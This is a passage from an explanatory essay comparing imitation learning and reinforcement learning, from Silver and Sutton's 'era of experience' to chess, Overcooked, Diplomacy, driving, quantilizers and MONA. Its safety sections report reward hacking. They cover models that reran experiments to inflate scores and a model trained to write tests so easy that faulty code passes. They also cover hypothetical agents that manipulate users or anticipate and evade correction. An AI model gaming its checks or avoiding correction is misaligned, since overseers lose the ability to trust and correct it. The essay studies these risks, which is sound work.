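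In that comparison, learning from results did better than copying, even when the examples to copy were the best available. However, the system only chose among replies and didn't train the language model to write better ones, so it wasn't full reinforcement learning. For models that companies had already trained extensively, the gain was only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their 12 replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

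In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The score measured changes of opinion and did not penalise false claims. Participants in the 2026 experiments could hardly have supplied that penalty, because the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had made things up.

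### What a task needs

Reinforcement learning needs a score that still measures the right thing after a system has searched hard for ways to raise it. Chess has such a score, and so does proving a theorem that people have stated correctly in Lean. How much people change their opinions is a trustworthy score if the goal is only to persuade them, but not if the goal is to inform them.

Reinforcement learning also needs many cheap trials. Persuasion is cheaper to test than AI research, but people's answers vary a lot. If opinion changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 800 conversations with each version of a system, by the same formula as for training runs. A research project can afford that, but a self-taught Go program plays that many games in moments.

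Finally, some attempts must succeed from the start, or training has nothing to reinforce. On average, one success costs the price of an attempt divided by the chance of success. At a 2% chance, a correct answer to a mathematics problem costs about 50 cents if each attempt costs 1 cent, and a successful research project costs about $250,000 if each attempt costs $5,000.

A bad score is the most serious of these problems because more training makes the results worse. Expensive trials mainly slow progress, and better simulators or cheaper computing can reduce their cost. A lack of early success is often the easiest to fix, because developers can start with simpler versions of the task, as in the Generals.io work, or train the system on human examples first.

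## Should a system meant to surpass people learn from human data first?

Human examples make early success more likely, but they also steer a system towards what people already do. A program can learn Go without human examples because even random play produces winners. For open-ended work, such as mathematics in ordinary language, every leading system so far has started from human text. Some researchers expect the next advances to come mostly from systems' own experience, and one of them has raised $1.1 billion for a company that plans to use no human data.

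### Silver and Sutton's argument

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that new AI agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from experience, meaning data an agent produces by acting and observing the results. Silver worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, and Sutton helped found reinforcement learning.

Their first premise is that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that can still improve a strong system. They give no measurement, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers, cites an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. A shortage is a good reason to look for another source of data, but not to discard the text that exists.

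Silver and Sutton also argue that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs are not in human data. A system that learns to reason from people inherits their mistakes. If it had learned from people 5,000 years ago, it might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these views by testing them against the world, and an AI system would have to do the same. This seems right, but it only shows that a system needs experiments at some point. It could still learn from human data first, as Einstein learned Newton's physics before he replaced it.

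*From AGI to ASI* raises a stronger version of this worry, according to Wallstreetcn's *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*. Systems trained on human concepts may be good at recombining them but have no mechanism for finding new ones. In the report's example, a model trained only on science from before Newton would struggle to derive general relativity. Mathematical results from 2026 are mixed evidence. The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis mostly combined known ideas, but Claude's suggestion of a long chain of theta lifts looks new, even though Claude learned from human text first. If there is a barrier, it isn't absolute in mathematics, where a system can check a new idea without a physical experiment.

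The last premise is about rewards. If an expert rates a system's proposals before anyone has tried them, the system can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton want grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of what the system does. A person can still provide a grounded reward, for example by rating a cake after eating it rather than judging the written recipe. The reward could be a student's exam results for a system that teaches languages, or the measured strength of a new alloy for one that designs materials.

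The essay's leading example is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated about 100 million of its own. But AlphaProof also started from a pretrained language model, so it learned from human data first and from experience afterwards. This is compatible with the essay's prediction that experience will "dwarf" human data, which allows for some human data at the start.

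### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver's company, the London start-up Ineffable Intelligence, goes further than the essay. He left DeepMind and became a director of the start-up in January 2026. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in Europe. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describe the plan as a "superlearner" that acquires everything from motor skills to scientific breakthroughs through its own experience: "No pre-training. No imitation." Such a system would have to rediscover language and mathematics before it could improve on them.

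In a 2025 talk, Silver gave one reason for starting without human knowledge. He said that supplying it "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how a system can learn for itself to solve problems (Physics World, 2025). This is a fair scientific motive, but someone who wants the most capable system as soon as possible might need a different method.

Three of the six cofounders who joined Silver this year had worked with him on AlphaStar, which reached StarCraft II's top league only when training started from human games. They therefore know firsthand how hard it is to train such a system without human data. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, has also used AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, and Kahn takes Oh's hiring as a sign that the company will try to automate part of its research.

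Sutton has founded a separate company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they emphasize continual learning. A language model's weights, the adjustable numbers in its network, stay fixed once training ends, however many conversations it has. Sutton and Javed want an agent whose weights keep changing as it works. They argue that because the world is vastly more complex than any agent, an agent's knowledge will always be a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to whatever part of the world it is in.

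For the same reason, Sutton calls training on synthetic data "a big mistake". Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echolocation. An expert would have to work out how such a drone should sense its surroundings before anyone could generate useful training data for it. The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies have trained mostly in simulation and done well. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to build and repeatedly correct those simulators, and that an agent should instead learn and correct its own model of the world.

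The racing drones support the interviewer's position on narrow tasks, since they beat champions after training in simulators whose physics was only roughly right. Javed's reply is stronger for tasks that nobody knows how to simulate. It may also apply to Ineffable, because Huang and Lin write that its agent will learn "in a world built to teach it", which suggests a simulation, and Sutton says any simulation of the real world is "microscopic". The essay's two authors may have quite different sources of experience in mind.

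Sutton is also less strict about human data than Ineffable's investors. He sees nothing wrong with a system starting with some prior knowledge and then learning more, but he complains that researchers attached to human knowledge have tended to neglect learning. He doesn't expect future robots to start from scratch, because it will be easier to copy an experienced robot and let the copy keep learning.

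### When a human start helps

Starting from human data can slow learning. In the earlier example with three actions, a policy that begins as a copy of its demonstrators takes about 125 updates to make the best action its most likely choice, because the demonstrators rarely chose it. Under the same update rule, a policy that starts with a probability of one third for each action chooses the best action 80% of the time after about 18 updates.

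Suppose there are a million actions and only one earns a reward. A random policy needs a million attempts on average to find it, while a policy trained to imitate people who choose it 2% of the time needs 50. Human data speeds up the search when people choose good actions more often than chance would, and slows it when they choose them less often.

Random self-play in Go produces rewards from the first day because every game has a winner. Random text would almost never earn a reward. A model that picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 will write a particular 20-token answer about once in 10^100 attempts. Even if a trillion different answers were acceptable, it would produce one of them only about once in 10^88 attempts.

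*From AGI to ASI* argues that brute-force search fails almost everywhere outside toy problems, and that breakthroughs have come from making search more efficient, for instance with better prior assumptions about where to look. Pretraining on human text supplies a great many such assumptions. Silver and Sutton concede that their own field, reinforcement learning, mastered many simulated tasks with exact rewards but didn't extend to open-ended problems, and that human data then provided the missing breadth.

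One could test whether human data also lowers the level a system finally reaches by training the same system several times with different amounts of that data, and recording how fast each version improved and where it levelled off. AlphaGo Zero's win over AlphaGo Master suggests that it might, but the two programs differed in more than their use of human games.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue varied the amount of pretraining data in an experiment with a tiny language model, using artificial text instead of human text. Reinforcement learning couldn't make up for settings that were too rare in pretraining, so too little pretraining data lowered the model's final performance rather than just slowing its progress, at least with the amount of training they used.

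In other games, whether a system learned from human games has depended on more than the size of the game. The best programs for Stratego and Generals.io did not use human games. Neither did OpenAI Five, though it relied on rewards and scripts written by people who knew Dota 2. Human knowledge can enter through the reward as well as through examples, so a claim that a system learned "from scratch" should account for both.

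In language, nobody has yet shown a comparable result from a random start. Even R1-Zero, which had no worked solutions to copy, began with pretraining. *From AGI to ASI* reports that over the last year, the stages after general pretraining have begun to use as much computation as pretraining itself, or more. These later stages often include artificial reinforcement learning tasks and carefully selected data. Developers are therefore moving in the direction that Silver and Sutton recommend, though they still start from human data. The same report lists pretraining by reinforcement learning, which is close to Ineffable's plan, among speculative changes such as analog computing.

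Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, names four other routes past human level: scaling up models and data, new technological paradigms, better coordination among AI agents, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. These routes can be combined, and some work even if each system is only about as good as a person. According to *From AGI to ASI*, it is hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person thinks, would together be superintelligent. OpenAI's use of 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem is a small step in that direction. On this route, it would matter much less if a system that learned from human data first levelled off at human ability.

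### Can anyone write a safe reward?

Someone or something has to choose the grounded rewards an agent learns from. Silver and Sutton suggest using a second neural network to choose them for each user. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken into one reward, then adjust the mixture based on how satisfied the user is. They argue that people could often correct a bad reward gradually this way, but say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

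Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that the most powerful future systems will be reinforcement learning agents of roughly this kind. Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give such agents safe goals, argues that nobody yet knows how to do it. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for a student's Spanish results could bribe the examiner. If the user's satisfaction is part of the reward, the agent can increase its reward by pressuring or manipulating the user into reporting more satisfaction.

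Byrnes thinks adjusting the mixture doesn't solve this, because the second network only chooses among the rewards available to it. If all of them would lead a capable agent to behave dangerously, choosing better among them doesn't help. Developers now deal with such problems by switching the system off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects that to keep working for some time, then fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and avoid it.

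His argument also gives a reason other than speed to start from human data. Pretraining turns what people write directly into what a language model does, so the model picks up roughly human tendencies, including kindness and respect for norms. An agent that only observes people learns facts about them. If it sees a man queue for ice cream, it learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but it has no reason to queue unless it already wants some. It could likewise learn exactly what upsets people without caring whether they are upset. In a follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2*, he adds that the rewards for such agents are written in code rather than ordinary language, so he expects reward hacking to return as a serious problem.

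The first part of this case has good support, since reward hacking already happens. The claim that an agent trained only by experience would almost certainly be indifferent to people is harder to assess, because nobody has built a powerful one. Starting from human data also gives only partial protection. The two models that reran near-identical experiments to inflate their scores for Epoch AI had both started from human text. Byrnes judged in April 2025 that language models owed their abilities overwhelmingly to pretraining, and he saw more ruthless behaviour as reinforcement learning grew. If the later training stages now use at least as much computation as pretraining, any protection from the human text may be weakening.

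Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human ways of thinking could make systems harder to interpret. But they also argue that the physical world would slow AI progress, because experiments take time and even a drug designed with AI still needs trials. This would slow an agent much less if it did most of its learning in a simulated world.

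## Which methods suit human-level, human-like and superhuman aims?

Imitation learning suits systems meant to behave like people, while reinforcement learning suits systems meant to outperform them. Systems that have to work alongside people usually do best with a combination of the two. Some safety researchers also want to keep AI close to human behaviour, or to limit how hard it optimises, even where stronger systems are possible.

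### Matching, resembling or beating people

Suppose a chess site wants a practice opponent for players rated 1500. If the program only has to match their results, it needs to score 50% against them. It could do that by playing superb moves most of the time and occasionally giving away a piece, which no person would do. To behave like them, it must choose the moves they would, including their typical mistakes. If it only has to beat them, it doesn't need to resemble them.

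In the earlier example with three actions, the demonstrators chose A, B and C 70%, 28% and 2% of the time, and averaged a reward of 0.536. A policy that chooses A 91% of the time and C 9% of the time earns the same average but never chooses B, so it is human-level but not human-like. Minimising the cross-entropy leads to the demonstrators' mixture, while maximising the reward leads to choosing C every time.

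A perfect imitator would be human-level as well as human-like, but real ones often perform below human level. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that imitation models tend to play chess, Go and the board game Diplomacy worse than the people they learned from. A developer who wants human-level results but doesn't need human-like behavior can instead use reinforcement learning and stop training when the score is high enough, or weaken a stronger system.

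### Predicting human chess moves

Chess sites usually weaken an engine by limiting how far it looks ahead. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested whether this makes engines play like people. They took positions from Lichess games in nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900, and counted how often each engine chose the move the person had played.

Limiting Stockfish's search makes it weaker but doesn't make it play like a weaker person. Versions with different search limits matched between 33% and 41% of the human players' moves. All of them matched 1900-rated players better than 1100-rated ones, and the versions that searched furthest best predicted players of almost every level. Leela Chess Zero, a self-taught program, matched at most 46%, and stopping its training early didn't make it resemble players of any particular rating either.

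The researchers then built Maia, which uses a network similar to Leela's but learns from human games. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games from one rating band. The versions they list matched 51% to 53% of players' moves at their best, and each was most accurate for players rated near those whose games it had learned from. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting blunders. Training on 12 million human games produced a good model of club players, although the same number of self-play games is enough to make a Leela network superhuman.

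Even a perfect model of human play would mispredict many moves, because people of the same rating choose different moves in the same position. If 55% of players castle in some position, no single prediction can be right more than 55% of the time there.

The most accurate successor, Maia-3, matches 57.1% of moves on a different set of games. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used one network design for both human-like and superhuman play. The design is unrelated to the similarly named networks that learned from weak players' games. It became Maia-3 when trained on human games, and when trained on Leela's self-play games it made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger than an older design did. The same kind of network can therefore learn to be human-like or superhuman, depending on whose moves it learns to predict.

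Search lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because club players don't calculate like an engine. The strongest players calculate much more. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) gave a model Maia-3's 16 most likely moves, along with Stockfish's evaluation of each, and trained it to predict what people had played. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1% for players rated above 3000 in fast games, but hardly changed for those rated between 2500 and 2600. The top group had only about 100 people, and Carlson had to remove many computer-run accounts, which made up most of the raw data at that level.

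### Why self-play partners fail with people

A chess program benefits when its opponent makes a mistake, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the program plans for a perfect opponent and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the person errs. In the cooperative game, it plans for a perfect partner and expects 8 points, but both players get 1 when the person errs.

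One study tested the problem in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a plate and serve it. Agents trained by self-play worked very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a model of human play. In one ring-shaped kitchen, the agents had adapted to partners who walked only clockwise or only anticlockwise. People did not keep to one direction, so the agents kept bumping into them until the person gave way.

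In the alternative, the researchers trained an imitator on a few games between pairs of people in each kitchen, then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play with it. In a study with 60 people, this agent did better than the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and about as well in the other two. In some cases it also did better with a person than two people did together. Imitation provided a model of the human partner, and reinforcement learning found a good way to work with that partner, which can be better than what a person would do.

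Variety among the partners might explain part of the gain, because the imitator behaved less predictably than a self-play agent. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely to be the whole explanation, but later work suggests variety does help. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained agents with varied and deliberately imperfect partners, which helped the agents work with 40 human participants. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners and beat earlier methods in games with simulated people.

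Language models offer another source of shared habits. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a harder version of *Overcooked*. In one kitchen, self-play agents averaged 172 points with themselves but only 36 with agents from separate runs of the same training. When GPT-6 Astra wrote the policies as computer programs, they averaged 198 with themselves and 191 with programs from separate runs. The model was told to aim for cooperation with unfamiliar partners, and its pretraining may also have given separate runs similar expectations, but the study doesn't separate these causes.

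The same researchers combined the approaches in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. They had a language model read the signalling conventions that human players use and write a program that followed them. They then trained a neural network by self-play, adding a cross-entropy term that penalised departures from the program's moves. The network scored 22.0 out of 25 when paired with a bot that follows the human conventions, compared with 5.6 for the best earlier method they tested. None of these tests used human partners.

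### Rewarding Diplomacy agents for winning and for staying human

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They can support one another's units, and winning is almost impossible without some cooperation. In the version that Bakhtin and colleagues studied, players can't send messages, so they signal their intentions only through moves. DORA, an earlier agent trained by self-play from scratch, was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game it did poorly with anyone except copies of itself.

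Bakhtin and colleagues changed the objective. Each player maximises

expected reward − λ × KL(π, τ), where KL(π, τ) = Σ π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)]

Here π is the player's policy and τ, called the anchor, is a policy that imitates human players. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far π is from τ, and is zero when they are equal. DeepNash used a similar penalty in Stratego to prevent cycling, but its reference policy came from its own training rather than from people.

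For a single decision in which action a earns u(a), the best policy is

π(a) = τ(a)e^(u(a)/λ) / Σ_b τ(b)e^(u(b)/λ)

The table applies this to the three actions, with rewards of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9.

| λ | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 70% | 28% | 2% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 67% | 30% | 3% | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 30% | 43% | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 1% | 3% | 96% | 0.89 |
| Close to 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.90 |

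A large λ gives imitation and a small one gives pure reward maximisation. An action that the anchor never takes keeps a probability of zero at any positive λ, however good it is, so the anchor needs to give unusual moves a nonzero probability.

The new agent, Diplodocus, used several values of λ to model how closely other players might follow human habits, but a low λ for most of its own moves. It therefore predicted roughly human behaviour from others and searched for a strong reply.

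In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game had one agent and six anonymous humans. An average player would score about 14%.

| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank by Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger human penalty | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker human penalty | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best reply to an imitation model | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 32 |

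The ranking covers the 43 participants, including the agents, who played at least five games. Each agent's score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or better than BRBot, which was trained in much the same way as the *Overcooked* agent. But in a larger set of games among programs, both versions of Diplodocus scored at least 28%, while BRBot scored 18%.

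Starting from human data was not enough to keep an agent human-like. Diplodocus was penalised throughout training for departing from human play, and it kept predicting human moves accurately. Another agent began as an imitator but then trained by self-play without this penalty, and its predictions of human moves got worse as training went on. A plan that relies on pretraining to keep a system close to human behaviour can therefore fail, because later reinforcement learning can undo the effect.

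The approach also works during search. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) kept a chess and Go program's search close to an imitation model. The program predicted human moves better than the imitation model did and won more than 85% of its games against that model. Search of this kind can make a program both stronger and more human-like when the imitation model plays worse than the people it copies.

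### Driving among people

A self-driving car should avoid crashes better than people do, but it also has to fit in with human drivers. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), researchers at the self-driving car company Waymo, first tried plain imitation, but even 30 million examples were not enough to handle complex situations. They improved results by adding artificial mistakes to the training data and penalising the car for collisions and for leaving the road.

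*Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) combined imitation of more than 100,000 miles of city driving with reinforcement learning on simple rewards. Imitation did well in easy situations that the data covered. In the hardest test situations, the combination had over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues went further in *Robust autonomy emerges from self-play* (2025) by using no human driving data. They trained a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of driving in a fast simulator called Gigaflow, where copies of the policy controlled all the traffic. They tested it on three driving benchmarks that run on other simulators.

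Gigaflow's success still depended on human judgement, because its developers tuned nine reward terms. Self-play was not essential for the benchmark scores. *CaRL* (2025) used ordinary reinforcement learning with a simpler reward and a thousandth as much simulated experience, and scored 93.1 on one of the benchmarks, compared with Gigaflow's 93.8. The two projects still needed similar amounts of computing, because Gigaflow's simulator is so fast.

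*TerraZero* (2026) notes that Gigaflow trained on variations of a small set of artificial maps. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) built on the same ideas using a map of Tartu, Estonia, but its policies fell short of Gigaflow's results. The policies exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other cars to cooperate. A car that trains only with copies of itself can learn to expect others to give way, which is dangerous if human drivers don't.

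Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches directly in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They trained self-play policies with a simple reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. For some policies, the reward also included a penalty for departing from an imitation model. They tested the policies on 10,000 nine-second scenes in which the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

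| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 0.755 |
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with a human penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.725 |

Imitation alone produced the most human-like driving, but the combined method was the safest. With only 30 minutes of data, imitation alone caused collisions in 12.5% of scenes. The combined method needs so little human data because it learns how to drive from about 60 years of simulated experience and uses the human data only to learn which of many workable styles people use. An earlier project, *SPACeR* (2025), used an imitation model trained on the full data set for the same purpose.

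The penalty here is KL(τ, π), which reverses the order of the two policies used in Diplomacy. It grows mainly when the car's policy gives very low probability to something that people often do. Without the penalty, the policy drove fast and squeezed through narrow gaps, finishing a scene in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 with the penalty. Its crashes were also more severe, with about 23% of its at-fault collisions involving a change in speed above 15 miles an hour, compared with 2% for the policy with the penalty.

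Recorded traffic can't react to the car, so these rates don't predict safety on real roads. In the 200 hardest scenes, the combined method still caused collisions at least 2% of the time. But the comparison suggests that a company that wants realistic simulator traffic might choose the imitation method, while one that wants a car to carry passengers should prefer the combined method.

### Safety arguments for staying near human behaviour

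People can judge behaviour more easily when it is familiar. A driver can usually guess what a human-like car will do at a junction, and a programmer can more easily check code that follows common practice. If a system finds a strategy that no person would consider, its overseers may not know whether the strategy is very good or dangerous.

Imitation is also less likely to exploit errors in the reward. Suppose one action in a million gets a high score by mistake and would do great harm. A perfect imitator takes it as often as people do, about once in a million decisions. But a system that has learned to maximise the score takes it every time, which is an extreme case of reward hacking.

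Jessica Taylor proposed a compromise in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer ranks actions by expected reward, keeps the top fraction q of a trusted distribution, such as human behaviour, and picks at random from what is left. In the example with three actions and q = 0.1, the top 10% is all of C's 2% plus 8% from B, so the quantilizer chooses C 20% of the time and B 80%. Its average reward is 0.66, compared with 0.54 for imitation.

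The advantage is a firm limit on harm, because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was for people. With q = 0.1, the one-in-a-million action comes up at most once in 100,000 decisions. A KL penalty gives no such limit, because the factor e^(u/λ) can make even a very rare action almost certain if the faulty reward for it is high enough.

The limit is weaker over many decisions. If the quantilizer chooses each step of a six-step plan separately, the whole plan can become 10⁶ times as likely as before. Choosing between whole plans avoids this, but requires a way to generate and compare them.

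Other proposals change what earns the reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for all the rewards that follow it:

r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

MONA gives it only the immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of whether the step looks useful for the future:

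r_t + approval_t

In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning trained it to write tests so easy that faulty code would pass. Under MONA, the later reward for passing the tests didn't reinforce writing easy ones. But MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. It also misses good plans that the overseer can't recognise, a drawback Silver and Sutton also see in expert ratings.

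*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate how likely statements are to be true, without pursuing goals in the world. Such a system could predict better than people, as a weather model trained on measurements can. It could also check another system's proposed actions and block any that are too likely to cause harm.

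Bengio and colleagues don't recommend simple imitation, because people deceive others and try to preserve themselves, and a system that copies people may learn to do the same. They propose a non-agentic predictor instead, but someone could make it part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. Keeping it non-agentic therefore depends on how people use it as well as how they train it.

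### Objections to stopping at human level

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, note that systems trained to imitate people can also learn their errors, particularly in unusual situations. Maia is meant to blunder like a club player, but a medical system should not reproduce human mistakes. Waymo's researchers found that an imitator is predictable only in situations its training data cover.

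The limits may also make a system much less useful. Suppose people would find a certain proof once in a billion attempts. For a quantilizer to produce that proof reliably, q must be about one in a billion, and then it could make a harmful action a billion times as likely as it is among people. The guarantee is therefore strong if the system only needs to do a little better than people, but almost worthless if it needs to do something they practically never do. A company that accepts the limits may also lose business to one that doesn't.

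How much performance a system gives up by acting like a human depends on the task. In Diplomacy and driving, staying close to human behaviour improved results because success depended on other people. In Go, the self-taught network played less like professionals and won much more often. The safety case for human-like systems is easiest to accept where they would work among people anyway.

Finally, an imitator may not stay at human level. It can avoid errors that only some of its teachers make, and a company can run many fast copies of it. Developers could also let a limited optimiser improve slightly on human behaviour, train a new imitator on the improved behaviour, and repeat. With q = 0.1, each round can make an action up to ten times as likely, so six rounds could make it a million times as likely as it was for people. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman through a similar loop, by learning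 to imitate its own search. Keeping a system near human level therefore requires a limit on the whole process as well as on each round.

### Choosing a method

| Aim | Available signal | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Match people's results | Good demonstrations | Imitation |
| Match people's results | A reliable score | Reinforcement learning, stopped at the target |
| Behave like people | Records of their decisions | Imitation, with separate skill levels if needed |
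| Work well with people | A shared score and some human examples | Reinforcement learning with human-like partners or a human penalty |
| Surpass people | A reliable score and many cheap trials | Reinforcement learning, with self-play in two-sided games |
| Surpass people | Measured correct answers | Supervised learning |
| Improve on people cautiously | An imperfect score and trusted human behaviour | A quantilizer, or step-by-step approval where overseers can judge each step |
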